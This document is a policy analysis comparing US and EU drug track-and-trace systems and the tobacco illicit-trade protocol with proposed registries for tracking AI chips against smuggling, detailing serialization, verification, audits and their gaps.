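# Drug and Tobacco Track-and-Trace Regimes as Precedents for Tracking AI Chips

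## What is track and trace, and why compare AI chips with drugs and cigarettes?

Track and trace means following individual products through a supply chain. Tracking is knowing where a product is now, and tracing is reconstructing where it has been. Governments have required it for medicines and cigarettes, which pass through several firms between the factory and the buyer. AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models, also change hands several times after they leave the factory, and some end up in places where US law forbids their sale.

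Three regimes serve as precedents. Under the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, data about each sale travel with the medicine from the maker to the wholesaler and onward, as ISM's *The Pharmaceutical Industry’s Track-and-Trace Test* (2026) describes. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Falsified medicines*, since February 2019 makers of most prescription medicines in the European Union have had to put a unique code on every pack and upload it to a central database, and pharmacies check the code before they hand over the pack. The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products is a treaty under the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control and has been in force since September 2018. It commits its parties to a global regime built from national tracking systems that the parties control.

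### Codes and records

A lot number, or batch number, covers everything a factory made in one run under the same conditions. That is enough for a recall. But if a factory ships 10,000 packs under one lot number and a thief takes 500 of them, nothing printed on the stolen packs distinguishes them from the rest. Serialization solves this by giving each pack its own serial number. Two different products may carry the same serial number, so the WHO's *Policy paper on traceability of medical products* (2021) defines the unique identifier as a serial number combined with a product code. Egypt, for example, requires each medicine pack to carry a small square barcode containing the product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date.

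WHO considers lot numbers suitable for recalls, but unit codes better for investigating fakes, cargo theft and diversion. Unit codes cost much more because manufacturers need new packaging equipment, their lines run slower and they reject more packs. Firms downstream also have to read the codes and manage the data.

Aggregation is the record of which packs are in which case and which cases are on which pallet. It lets workers scan a pallet's code once instead of opening the pallet and scanning every pack. They are then inferring from the record which packs are there, so if a packer put a pack in the wrong case, every later scan of that case repeats the mistake until someone opens the case.

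A transaction record lists who transferred a given unit, who received it, and on what date. Verification means reading the code on a unit and comparing it with data that the maker or an authority holds, often in a shared database called a repository. The last holder in the supply chain marks the unit's code as used, which is called decommissioning. Any other unit with the same code will then fail verification and set off an alert.

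WHO points out that successful verification confirms that a pack's code is genuine and shows its status, but cannot establish what is inside the pack. A genuine pack refilled with chalk would still pass. The EU therefore requires an anti-tampering device on the pack as well as the code.

### Fakes, diversion and unpaid tax

A code may help against three different problems, and the laws do not all draw the lines between them in the same place.

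Fakes are products with a false identity. The European Medicines Agency distinguishes falsified medicines, which mimic real ones, from counterfeit medicines, which infringe a trademark or other intellectual property. The distinction matters because a falsified medicine can harm a patient regardless of who owns the brand.

Diversion involves genuine goods. A trader diverts a medicine, for example, by buying stock meant for one market and reselling it in another where he isn't allowed to sell it. The U.S. Code's definition of "illegitimate product" includes diverted and stolen medicines as well as counterfeit ones, so a genuine drug can still be illegitimate in the American supply chain.

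Tax evasion is the main financial problem in tobacco. A smuggled cigarette may be a genuine brand from a licensed factory, but nobody has paid duty on it where it is sold. The state loses revenue, and cheap cigarettes undercut taxes meant to discourage smoking. The treaty text attached to Vanuatu's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products (Ratification) Act* (2019) defines illicit trade as any conduct prohibited by law that relates to production, shipment, possession or sale, among other steps. The preamble excludes intellectual property from the treaty's scope.

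These problems call for different data. To catch a fake, a pharmacist only has to look up whether the maker issued the code and whether anyone has already used it. Diversion is harder to catch because an investigator has to know where the unit was supposed to go and who held it last. To catch unpaid tax, a customs officer needs to know the intended market and whether the duty was paid. One pack can involve two of these problems, since smuggled cigarettes are usually both diverted and untaxed. A system built only to detect fakes may be of no use for investigating diversion.

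### One unit, three ways of recording it

Suppose a maker puts the code 7731 on a unit, such as a box of pills or an AI accelerator, and sells it to a distributor, who sells it to a reseller, who sells it to a user. For pills, the "user" is the pharmacy or hospital, because the records do not follow the patient. The table shows what each of three designs would record.

| Event | Full transaction chain | Check only at the end | Reports to an authority at every step |
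|---|---|---|---|
| Maker packs unit 7731 | Maker stores the code | Maker uploads the code to a repository | Maker reports the code |
| March 3: maker sells to distributor | Maker passes on a transaction record; both firms keep it | Nothing | Both firms report the transfer |
| March 10: distributor sells to reseller | Distributor passes on a record; both firms keep it | Nothing | Both firms report the transfer |
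| March 24: reseller sells to user | Reseller passes on a record; both parties keep it | User scans the unit; the repository confirms the code and marks it as used | Both parties report the transfer |

WHO uses "full track and trace" for any system with a record or a check at every change of owner, whether firms keep the data themselves or send them to one place. If firms keep the data, an investigator tracing a chip has to ask the maker who bought it, then the distributor, then the reseller, and she relies on each of them to answer promptly and truthfully, whereas if firms report to an authority, she can run a single query. The tobacco treaty is closer to the second arrangement, since it defines tracking and tracing as monitoring and re-creation of a product's route "by competent authorities or any other person acting on their behalf".

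The check at the end has the virtue of being cheap. It limits the number of firms that must connect their data systems and the amount of data they must exchange, as the Global Health Supply Chain Program's *Key Considerations for Centralized Traceability Approaches* (2022) notes. The price is that the distributor and the reseller leave no trace. (The EU's version is not quite this pure, because wholesalers must also scan some packs, depending on where they bought them.)

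A counterfeiter might photograph code 7731 and print it on a fake. If only pharmacists scan codes, at the end of the supply chain, the first unit scanned passes and the second sets off an alert. The pharmacist then knows that two units share a code but not which one is fake. If the fake was scanned first, the genuine unit fails. A fake sold in a street market, where nobody scans codes, goes undetected.

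With a full transaction chain, the counterfeiter also has to explain how he got the unit. A buyer who asks for the transaction record can find out that 7731 went to the reseller and not to the counterfeiter, but a buyer who only asks the maker whether 7731 exists will be told that it does. If firms report to an authority, the conflict appears in one database as soon as a second firm reports the code, possibly well before either unit reaches a user.

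Regulators have added several defenses against copying. WHO lists random serial numbers in the EU, proof of the chain of ownership in the United States, and cryptographic codes in Russia. Random numbers stop a counterfeiter from guessing valid codes, but not from copying one from a real pack.

If a thief takes unit 7731 from the distributor's warehouse on March 5, none of the designs registers the theft, and the distributor finds out by counting stock. The code is still active in the end-check repository, so if the thief gets the unit into a pharmacy, it passes the scan as a genuine unit. The scan fails only if the distributor has reported the loss and someone has blocked the code, which requires the distributor to know which codes were on the missing pallet. With a full transaction chain, the last record names the distributor as the owner. The thief has no transaction record to hand over,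 so a buyer who insists on one will refuse the unit. An authority that receives every report also has a lead on the theft if a firm that never dealt with the distributor reports 7731 as its own.

The reseller might sell the unit out of the chain, shipping it on March 24 to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. If he records nothing, the end-check repository shows an active code, as it would for a unit on a warehouse shelf. With either of the fuller designs, the records end at the reseller, so an inspector can ask him to produce the unit.

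The reseller can also lie by recording a sale to an accomplice, perhaps a shell company with a plausible address, who then confirms it. The records are now complete but false, so an authority can't detect the lie from them and someone has to look for the unit itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar check for chips, in which the latest holder on record is liable for a diverted chip and inspectors audit the register at random. Random audits would probably suffice, on this argument, because a data center able to train a leading model needs a great many chips, so a large diversion leaves many chances of detection. The liability rule looks weaker than the audits. It gives an established distributor a strong reason to vet its customers, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose by being the last holder on record.

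### Why AI chips raise the question

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have still moved chips there, by one estimate hundreds of thousands of them. In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that two features of the trade make smuggling easier. First, US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the country make them, where American police and customs cannot easily intervene. Second, the designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at each sale.

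An export control restricts where a product ends up and who uses it, but the seller often knows only who the first buyer is, and the government may know no more than that. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had "no reliable way" to know where chips would go after the initial export. Proposed registers of chip transfers are meant to fill this gap, as is the Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress that would require checks on the chips' location.

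Chips have one advantage over medicines, because their code need not be a printed label. Factories burn an identifier into the silicon of modern processors, typically recording the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it, according to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Changing such a code to another valid one is very hard. The blogger infers, without direct evidence, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still has an archive of these identifiers. Even if it does, that archive would not show where the chips went after leaving the factory. A smuggled AI chip is genuine and has a valid code, so it would pass the kind of check that European pharmacies perform.

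Existing proposals for chips therefore most resemble the design that requires reports at every step. For example, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would have to report transfers. Advocates and critics of a chip registry have mostly looked for precedents outside medicine and tobacco. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry to the accounting of nuclear material. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* draws on US arms-export rules and on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. It finds no US precedent for enforcing reports of transfers between two organizations that are both outside the country. *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, an essay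 on Schneier on Security, uses banks as a model, since they must verify their customers and pay heavy fines when they fail to. It urges chip firms to audit even their customers' customers.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of custody for high-performance chips and compares it to the systems that track pharmaceuticals, legal evidence and satellites. The comparison with drug tracking takes up a single clause before the paper turns to satellites for a fuller parallel. The paper borrows more from drug regulation when it discusses limits on chip production, where its models include the US Drug Enforcement Administration's production quotas for controlled substances and the factory audits of the American and European medicines agencies. Those controls apply to manufacturing and do not follow a pack through the supply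 chain. Nobody appears to have used cigarettes as the precedent. Any lessons for chips from the drug and tobacco regimes are therefore new analysis, inferred from how those regimes have worked in practice and how the chip trade differs.

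## How does the US drug law trace a package from factory to pharmacy?

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires a record of each sale to accompany the medicine. Its tracing duties are in section 582 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces them. At first companies only had to trace medicines by lot. Since November 27, 2023, the law has required them to trace each package, though the FDA delayed enforcement and still exempts small pharmacies.

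### The code and the sales records

The statute, reproduced in FDA's *Title II of the Drug Quality and Security Act*, defines a package as the smallest container the maker intends for individual sale to a pharmacy or other dispenser. For tablets, that is usually a bottle or a box. Each package carries a product identifier with four parts: the National Drug Code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiration date. The National Drug Code identifies the firm, the formulation and the package size, so all 100-tablet bottles of the same product share a code. The serial number distinguishes individual bottles. The maker must print all four parts both as readable text and in a two-dimensional barcode.

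Two documents go with each sale. One, the transaction information, gives the product's name, its strength and dosage form, the National Drug Code, the container size, the number of containers, the lot number, the date of the sale, the date of shipment if that is more than 24 hours later, and the names and addresses of the seller and the buyer. Since 2023 it must also include the product identifier of every package in the sale, so a seller of 48 bottles from one lot now has to list 48 serial numbers as well as the quantity and lot number.

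In the other document, the transaction statement, the seller affirms that it is authorized to trade, that it bought from an authorized party and received that party's records, and that it has systems for verifying products. It also affirms that it did not knowingly ship a suspect or illegitimate product, supply false information or alter the product's history. Because of the word "knowingly", a wholesaler whose supplier has deceived it can sign the statement honestly.

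Until November 2023, sellers also had to pass on a transaction history, which listed earlier sales, though not always back to the maker. A wholesaler that bought directly from the maker could leave out the lot number and the date of that first sale. If it sold to a second wholesaler, the history that the second one passed on began with the first wholesaler, not the maker. Congress let the requirement lapse on the day package-level tracing began. Companies must instead have systems to promptly gather the information on every sale back to the maker when an official, or an authorized company investigating a suspect product, asks for it. A pharmacist now gets a more precise record, but it covers only the last sale. For earlier sales, she has the wholesaler's statement that it bought from an authorized party.

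### From the packing line to the pharmacy

Suppose a maker fills a bottle of blood-pressure tablets and gives it the serial number 58K2. The maker prints the barcode and must keep the identifier on file for at least six years after it sells the bottle. A worker packs the bottle with 47 others from the same lot into a sealed case, which needs its own identifier. If the maker also records which 48 bottles are inside, the statute allows the wholesaler to infer the contents from the case's code, under conditions left to FDA to define.

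The maker then sells the case to a wholesaler. It must send the transaction information and transaction statement before or when ownership passes, and the wholesaler may not accept ownership without them. Since 2023, the law has required both documents to be electronic and the two companies' systems to be able to exchange them.

FDA's *DSCSA Standards for the Interoperable Exchange of Information for Tracing* (2023) recommends that companies exchange tracing information using EPCIS (Electronic Product Code Information Services), a data standard from the international standards organization GS1. An EPCIS file is essentially a list of events. One event might record the packing of 48 serialized packages into a case, and the next might record the shipment of that case. Each event includes a time, a place and the codes involved. Because the seller and the buyer describe events in the same way,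 the buyer's software can match the file to the goods on the loading dock.

EPCIS standardizes the form of the data, but companies still have to agree on how to send them. FDA does not require a particular technology and accepts email and web portals that use the standard. Eglovitch (2023) reported in *FDA finalizes guidance on standards for tracing products through supply chain* that the agency allowed these methods to accommodate smaller pharmacies, which may not have encrypted connections for exchanging EPCIS data. The guidance is not binding, so a company may use another approach if it satisfies the statute.

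At the wholesaler's warehouse, a worker opens the case and sends bottle 58K2 and three others to a pharmacy. The pharmacy's record must list those four serial numbers, which the wholesaler can no longer infer from the case, so someone has to scan the bottles. Under lot-level tracing, any four bottles from the lot would have matched the record.

Small pharmacies are an exception. FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024) lets their suppliers leave package identifiers out of the record. The exemption for companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians now runs until November 27, 2027, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. If one of these pharmacies buys bottle 58K2, the records may trace that bottle only as far as the wholesaler.

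The pharmacy must keep its records for six years, but it may hire another firm to hold them, including the wholesaler that sold it the medicine. This helps pharmacies that have no computer staff, and it also lets one company hold both records of a sale. An investigator then learns much less from comparing them than she would if the two records were independent.

The records stop at the pharmacy because dispensing a drug on a prescription does not count as a transaction under the Act. The Act also does not require pharmacists to scan the bottle at the counter or decommission its code, both of which pharmacists in the European Union must do.

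### Checking a returned bottle

Pharmacies return unsold medicines to wholesalers, which resell some of them. A dishonest pharmacy could keep a genuine bottle and return a fake. Before reselling a returned bottle, a wholesaler must therefore match it to the record of the original sale and verify its identifier with the maker, which has 24 hours to answer.

A large wholesaler deals with many makers, each with its own repository of codes, so the industry uses the Verification Router Service, a network that forwards each request to the right maker. *Verification Router Service Operational Guidance* (2019), from the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), the wholesalers' trade association, describes the process. The wholesaler scans the bottle, and its software sends the product number, serial number, lot number and expiration date to a service provider. The provider looks up the product number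 in a directory to find the network address of the repository responsible for that product. If one company has sold the rights to a medicine to another, the expiration date determines which company answers for a given bottle. The provider then forwards the request, through a second provider if the maker uses a different one, and the maker's repository compares the four items with its own data.

McKesson (2019), a presentation by one of the large US wholesalers, describes the reply as a yes or a no with an optional comment. The comment can matter more than the answer, because a maker may confirm the code but add that it has recalled the medicine. HDA's guidance also allows a "suspect" remark on a bottle whose code matches. After a "no", the maker can specify which items failed to match. GS1 wrote the message standard for these exchanges so that the wholesaler can decide at once whether to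 accept, reject or quarantine the product. According to McKesson's slides, the wholesaler must quarantine and investigate anything it cannot verify.

No single company runs the network. HDA's members tested nine methods of checking returns before choosing the router, mainly for its speed and security. They also liked a simpler method, in which each maker would send wholesalers the codes of every package it had sold them, and wholesalers would check returns against their own databases. But they judged that too few companies could supply that data by the 2019 deadline. Makers now have to send much the same data with every sale, so the simpler method looks more practical than it did then.

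The maker will also confirm a code that a counterfeiter has copied onto a fake. Copied codes are harder to use because the wholesaler must have a record of selling a bottle with the code 58K2. But if a pharmacy bought the real bottle and returned a fake with the same code, the fake would pass both checks.

### Handling a suspect bottle

Under the Act, a product is suspect if there is reason to believe that it may be counterfeit, diverted, stolen, dangerously adulterated or part of a fraudulent transaction. The company holding it must quarantine it, either in a separate area or by some other procedure that keeps it off the market, and promptly investigate with its trading partners. The investigation must include checking the sales records and the identifier. A pharmacy need only check three of its suspect packages or 10 percent of them, whichever is more, so a pharmacy with 200 suspect bottles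 must check 20.

If the company clears the product, it can be sold. If the company finds credible evidence of one of these problems, the product becomes "illegitimate". A pharmacy or wholesaler makes that finding together with the maker, and then has 24 hours to notify FDA and any immediate trading partners that may have received the product. Those companies must search their own stock, quarantine what they find and watch for later deliveries. The company that made the finding must also remove the product from the supply chain, and it must keep a sample for testing if FDA or the maker asks for one.

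The 24 hours start only when a company determines that a product is illegitimate. Before that, the statute requires only that the company investigate its suspicion "promptly", so a slow or reluctant company can delay the warning without clearly missing a deadline. Manufacturers must also give notice within 24 hours of determining that there is a high risk that a product is illegitimate, even if they have not yet established that it is.

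### Rebuilding a route without a central database

FDA does not routinely receive the sales records. Makers, wholesalers and pharmacies store them, and an official may ask for them during a recall or an investigation of a suspect or illegitimate product. The only public database that the Act's wholesaler provisions require FDA to keep lists wholesalers with their contact details and state licenses. The Act also repeatedly requires FDA to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A national database of sales records would have shown the government who buys what from whom, information that wholesalers guard closely.

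To trace bottle 58K2 back to its maker, an investigator has to ask each owner in turn, starting with the pharmacy. The pharmacy has two business days to answer. Since November 2023, makers and wholesalers have had 24 hours to answer, unless FDA sets another reasonable time. If the bottle passed through two wholesalers and every company used all its time, the trace would take about five days.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Ownership—But Not Physical Movement—of Selected Drugs Can Be Traced* (2020) tested this procedure. The office audits the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA. It chose 44 medicines that were at high risk of counterfeiting, diversion or theft and that high-risk pharmacies had billed to Medicare's drug insurance in early 2018. For each one, it asked the pharmacy for its records, then the wholesalers for the records they had received and sent, and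 finally the maker for its records. It compared the product, lot, quantity, buyer and seller at each step.

The office could trace ownership from the pharmacy back to the maker for 37 of the 44. Missing or mismatched entries prevented a full trace for six of the others. TheLAST trace stopped when a wholesaler refused to hand over its records, saying that complying with the law took too much time. Inspectors referred the company to FDA. A single uncooperative firm can stop a trace because no one else holds all of its information. The office deliberately picked risky medicines and pharmacies, so its results do not estimate how often tracing would succeed across the whole market. The test also took place when companies traced drugs by lot, so it does not measure how well they can now trace a single package.

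The records were worse at showing physical movement, and for 21 of the 44 medicines they did not show everywhere the goods had been. The Act requires records when ownership changes, and these must give the business addresses of the buyer and seller, which may be headquarters far from any warehouse. Many manufacturers also hire logistics companies to store and ship their products. These companies need a license, but the Act does not require the records to name them because they never own the medicine. They handled 15 of the 44 medicines, and the records named them for only eight of those.

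FDA staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) that shipping locations and the names of logistics companies are critical for finding out where diversion occurred. OIG recommended that FDA ask Congress for the power to require a medicine's complete physical path, and FDA agreed. Serial numbers don't provide that path, because a record can list 48 codes and two office addresses but omit the warehouse in between. A register of AI chips built on the same model could likewise list the company that owns an accelerator but omit the most important fact, which is the country the accelerator is in.

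Copied codes are also harder to spot without a shared database. The maker might notice if two pharmacies asked it to verify the same code, but the Act only requires pharmacies to ask during an investigation.

### Who may trade, and what the law leaves out

Since January 2015, makers and wholesalers have had to trade only with authorized partners, and the same rule applies to pharmacies. A maker is authorized if it has a valid registration with FDA. Wholesalers and logistics companies need a license, and a pharmacy needs one from its state. Congress told FDA to write national standards for wholesalers' licenses, and until those take effect, a valid state license is enough.

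The router network applies the rule to its own users. Under HDA's guidance, service providers should refuse access to any wholesaler whose license they cannot confirm and repeat the check at least once a month. One active state license is enough. FDA's website does not count as evidence, perhaps because wholesalers report their licenses to FDA only once a year.

Authorization probably prevents more diversion than the serial numbers do, because a thief with genuine bottles and codes still needs a licensed buyer willing to accept them. But a licensed wholesaler can buy stolen stock and invent a source for it. An investigator can expose the false source by asking the supposed seller for its record of the sale, unless that seller is an accomplice.

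The Act covers finished prescription drugs for people, so it excludes over-the-counter products and drugs meant only for animals. It also excludes blood for transfusion, certain radioactive drugs, imaging drugs, medical gases, homeopathic products, some intravenous fluids, and medicines that pharmacies compound under federal rules.

Some transfers of covered medicines need no record either. A company may move stock between its own subsidiaries, and hospitals under common control may share theirs. Deliveries in a public health emergency are exempt, as are free samples and the small quantities that pharmacies sell to doctors for use in their offices. Doctors who dispense medicines in the usual course of their practice do not have to keep tracing records. A wholesaler that never handles the goods it sells is exempt from most of the duties if the company shipping them sends the records to the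 pharmacy and includes the wholesaler's contact information.

The records also don't cover sellers who avoid the licensed trade. When an unlicensed website mails counterfeit pills to patients, no authorized trading partner is there to send it a transaction statement or refuse its goods. A missing sales record would not warn the patients, because even licensed pharmacies don't give them one. The Act also gives only officials and trading partners, not patients, the right to have a maker check a code.

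## How does the EU check a medicine pack without recording its route?

In the European Union, a medicine's maker registers the code on each pack in a database, and the pharmacy marks the code as used when it hands over the pack. Wholesalers check some packs but do not report their sales to the database, so it contains little about what happens between the factory and the pharmacy.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/62/EU* (2011), known as the Falsified Medicines Directive, requires a unique identifier and an anti-tampering device on most prescription medicines. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out the detailed rules. Lawmakers passed the Directive because fakes had reached patients through the legal supply chain as well as through illegal sellers. A check at the pharmacy can stop a fake no matter where it entered the legal chain.

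### The code and the seal

The European code contains nearly the same data as the American one, though some countries add a national number for purposes such as reimbursement. Makers must randomize the serial numbers so that the chance of guessing a valid one is below one in 10,000.

The anti-tampering device shows whether anyone has opened the pack since it left the maker, as the European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble. It can be as simple as a sticker over the carton's flap.

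The law is much vaguer about the seal than about the code. It requires only that the seal reveal tampering, and following an international standard for such seals is optional. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), a review of the system, found that the lack of precise requirements can make the seal less effective. In July 2026 the Commission expanded its guidance, though this creates no new obligations. According to Chambers' *European Commission publishes Version 22 of Q&A concerning safety features* (2026), a broken seal should now be visible on the pack, and the seal should last throughout the medicine's shelf life and withstand normal handling.

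Some legitimate packs have been opened. Parallel traders buy medicines in one EU country and sell them in another, and they may open a carton to replace the leaflet. They must check the original code and seal before opening it, then reseal the carton under the national authority's supervision and put their name on it. A pharmacist who sees traces of an earlier opening has to decide whether the trader's new seal explains them.

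### One pack from factory to patient

Suppose a maker packs tablets for sale in both Germany and Austria and gives one carton the serial number 4TQ9. Before releasing the carton, the maker uploads its code to the European hub, along with the product's name, the countries where it will be sold and a list of the wholesalers under contract to distribute it. The hub forwards the data to the German and Austrian repositories. It must keep a copy of the product and batch data, but not of the serial numbers, so the national repositories do the checking. The system handles 10 billion packs a year in 31 countries, according to *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (Mjaanes, 2025), a presentation by the general manager of the body that runs the hub.

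The maker ships the carton to one of its contracted wholesalers. That wholesaler does not have to scan it, and neither does the next one, because it received the carton from a contracted distributor. A third wholesaler would have to scan it, since its supplier has no contract with the maker. Wholesalers must also scan packs that pharmacies or other wholesalers return to them. The Commission chose these packs because fakes had entered the legal chain among them, and it thought checking every pack would burden wholesalers disproportionately.

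Whether a wholesaler must scan a pack depends on who shipped it. A wholesaler that buys from a trader that has no contract with the maker does not have to scan the goods if the maker ships them directly, according to an earlier version of the guidance, the European Commission's *Safety features for medicinal products for human use* (2024). Wholesalers have to check only the code, not the seal. They may scan one code for a whole case if the maker has recorded which packs are inside, but EU law does not require this recording, known as aggregation.

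At a pharmacy in Cologne, the pharmacist inspects the seal and scans the carton as she hands it over. Her software sends the code to the German repository, which must answer at least 95 percent of queries within 300 milliseconds. The code passes if its product code and serial number match an active entry in the repository. The repository then changes that entry from active to decommissioned and notifies the hub, which updates the Austrian repository. Scanning the pack this late also gives the pharmacist the latest information on whether the maker has recalled it or reported it stolen.

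If someone scanned the carton in France, where the maker never meant to sell it, the French repository would not contain the code. It would forward the query to the hub, which would look up the product's intended markets and check the German and Austrian repositories.

If the patient never collects the tablets, the same pharmacy can reactivate the code within 10 days. After that, the carton cannot go back into stock. These limits on time and place make it harder for criminals to reactivate used codes.

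### Scanning in practice

The check sometimes happens before the patient receives the medicine. Hospitals may decommission a pack at any time after delivery, provided they do not sell it on before it reaches the patient. If a hospital divides a pack among several patients, it must decommission the pack on first opening it. Countries may also have wholesalers decommission packs for dentists, prisons, schools and some other customers. A dentist then only has to inspect the seal, so a fake substituted after the wholesaler's scan will pass if its seal looks intact.

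Wholesalers must also decommission packs they export from the EU or send for destruction. Otherwise, traffickers could collect active codes from exported packs and print them on fakes for the European market.

Hospital pharmacies handle so many packs that they consider scanning each one an excessive burden. In 2018, a group of national experts proposed that hospitals scan a single code covering many packs. A wholesaler may not decommission packs for a hospital merely to save it work, but it can scan the packs and combine their codes into one, which the hospital then scans with its own account. This saves the hospital time but makes it rely on the wholesaler's list of what is in the delivery.

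Some pharmacists admit to skipping the decommissioning step. They told the consultants who prepared the Commission's 2024 review that suspected false alerts delayed their work and annoyed patients.

### When a counterfeiter copies the code

Suppose a counterfeiter photographs carton 4TQ9 and prints its code on a fake, which ends up at a pharmacy in Vienna. If the pharmacist in Cologne has already dispensed the genuine carton, the Austrian repository will list the code as decommissioned. The scan in Vienna fails, and the repository alerts the Viennese pharmacist and records a potential falsification. If the check indicates that the pack may not be authentic, she must not supply it and must inform the authorities.

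If the pharmacist in Vienna scans first, the fake passes and the genuine carton sets off the alert in Cologne. Investigators therefore need evidence beyond the alert to tell which carton is fake.

The organization running the repository first checks for technical causes, such as a missing upload or a pharmacist scanning one pack twice. If none explains the alert, the authorities take over. They can use the repository's audit trail, which logs every operation on a code, to find which pharmacy decommissioned 4TQ9 and when. They can then compare the seals and printing, have a laboratory test the tablets and ask each pharmacy who supplied its pack. But the pack that passed is probably in a patient's home by then, and the regulation does not require the repository to store any patient's name.

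A copied code is still of limited use to a counterfeiter. If he prints 4TQ9 on 1,000 fakes and every pharmacy scans its packs, at most one fake will pass. To sell 1,000 fakes through pharmacies, he needs 1,000 different active codes, and he has to get each fake scanned before the genuine pack with the same code.

Skipped scans make this easier for a counterfeiter. Mediapool's *Европейската система срещу фалшивите лекарства се сблъсква с трудности* reported a 2019 warning from the hub's operator that if a pharmacy sells a genuine pack without decommissioning it, a fake with the same code will pass. Nobody gets an alert, because the repository has recorded only one use of the code. The decommissioning rate was still only about 90 percent in December 2025, according to the operator's slides, Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*. A counterfeiter without access to a repository cannot easily tell which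 codes are still active, but he could collect empty cartons and hope that some of their codes still work.

Wholesalers' checks do not close this gap. A wholesaler's scan can detect an invented code or one that a pharmacy has already used, but not a copy of a code that is still active. Verifying a code leaves it active, so the genuine carton and the copy could both pass at different warehouses on the same day. The regulation requires an alert only when a check fails.

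### What the repository leaves out

The Commission acknowledged in its 2024 review that the system does not show where packs are or how much stock exists. If a maker uploads 10,000 codes for sale in Germany and pharmacies decommission 7,000, the other 3,000 packs may be in the maker's warehouse or at a wholesaler, or they may have been stolen. Some may be in patients' homes because a pharmacist skipped the scan.

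When a wholesaler does scan a pack, the audit trail records the scan and the account that made it. The Commission's guidance requires a separate account for every physical site, even if one company owns several. A scan therefore shows which building a pack was in on a particular day, whereas an American sales record may list only the addresses of two head offices. A register of AI chips could likewise require a separate account for each data center rather than each company.

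Repackaging makes a pack harder to follow. A parallel trader who changes the product code or batch number has to decommission the original code and put a new one on the carton. The hub links old codes to new ones only by batch, because the number of packs may change, so it cannot show which original pack became which repackaged one.

Wholesalers keep their own records outside the repository. For each transaction, the Directive requires them to record the date, product, quantity, supplier or customer and, for packs with safety features, the batch number. In Austria, members of the wholesalers' association PHAGO record the batch of every pack they deliver so they can act quickly on recalls, according to its *Wenn Fälschungen zur Gesundheitsgefahr werden* (2026). In January 2026, they dealt with recalls of more than 30 batches of medicines and health products.

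An investigator can use these records to trace a batch from firm to firm, much as in the United States before 2023. But if a wholesaler bought the same batch from two suppliers and one of them had mixed in fakes, the records would not show whose packs went to which pharmacy.

### The same packs under American law

Suppose a maker sells 10,000 packs to a wholesaler, which sells them all to large pharmacies. Under the American law, the buyer and seller in each of the two sales both keep a record of every pack's code, so the companies together store 40,000 entries. In the EU, the maker uploads 10,000 codes and the pharmacies change the status of each one. The wholesaler adds nothing to the repository because it received the packs directly from the maker. Each further wholesaler would add 20,000 entries in the United States and at most 10,000 scans in the EU.

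Actual EU traffic is heavier than this example suggests. Latvia's system handled 117 million transactions in 2025, but only 29.5 million of them decommissioned a pack, according to Jauns.lv's *За семь лет в Латвии выдано 187 млн рецептурных медикаментов* (2026). That is about four transactions per decommissioned pack. The larger saving probably comes from having fewer connections between companies, since a European wholesaler connects to one national repository while an American one exchanges files with every supplier and customer.

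The European design also shifts work from wholesalers to pharmacies. An American wholesaler that splits a case has to identify every package it sends to a large pharmacy, but the pharmacist does not have to scan anything at the counter. In Europe, more than 124,000 pharmacies are supposed to scan every pack that carries a code, and many deliveries from wholesalers need no scan.

American investigators can follow a single package from owner to owner, though they have to ask each company for its records. European investigators can learn from the audit trail where a pharmacist decommissioned a pack, but they may have only batch records for the earlier steps.

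### Should the EU add the route?

Manufacturers consulted for the Commission's 2024 review want to turn the system into full track and trace. Some national authorities agree, mainly because they hope to use it to monitor and prevent shortages. The review covered falsified medicines, so it mentions the proposal only in a footnote and does not estimate the cost.

Drug makers argue that the existing data are already useful. *Using the FMD data repositories for shortages monitoring*, from EFPIA, the trade association of research-based drug companies, says that the system gathers a great deal of information about the flow of medicines. Medicines for Europe, which represents the generics industry, suggests in its *EMVS techincal factsheet* (2025) that authorities could use the system to see how many packs manufacturers supply to each country. PGEU, the European pharmacists' association, disagreed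 in its *Statement on the potential use of the EMVS to monitor shortages* (2020), pointing out that the system checks packs only from end to end and that the regulation does not list shortages among the purposes for which authorities may use the data.

Authorities need better information about medicine shortages. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that companies' shortage reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) were incomplete, late and hard to compare. In 2023 EMA asked the two industry groups to test whether verification data could predict antibiotic shortages the following year, according to its *European Shortages Monitoring Platform (ESMP)* (2026).

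An authority could roughly estimate stocks without new scans by subtracting the packs that pharmacies have decommissioned from those that makers have uploaded. The estimate would be too high if pharmacies skipped scans, and a pack meant for both Germany and Austria would appear in both countries' totals. The estimate also would not show whether the stock was spread across the country or held in one warehouse.

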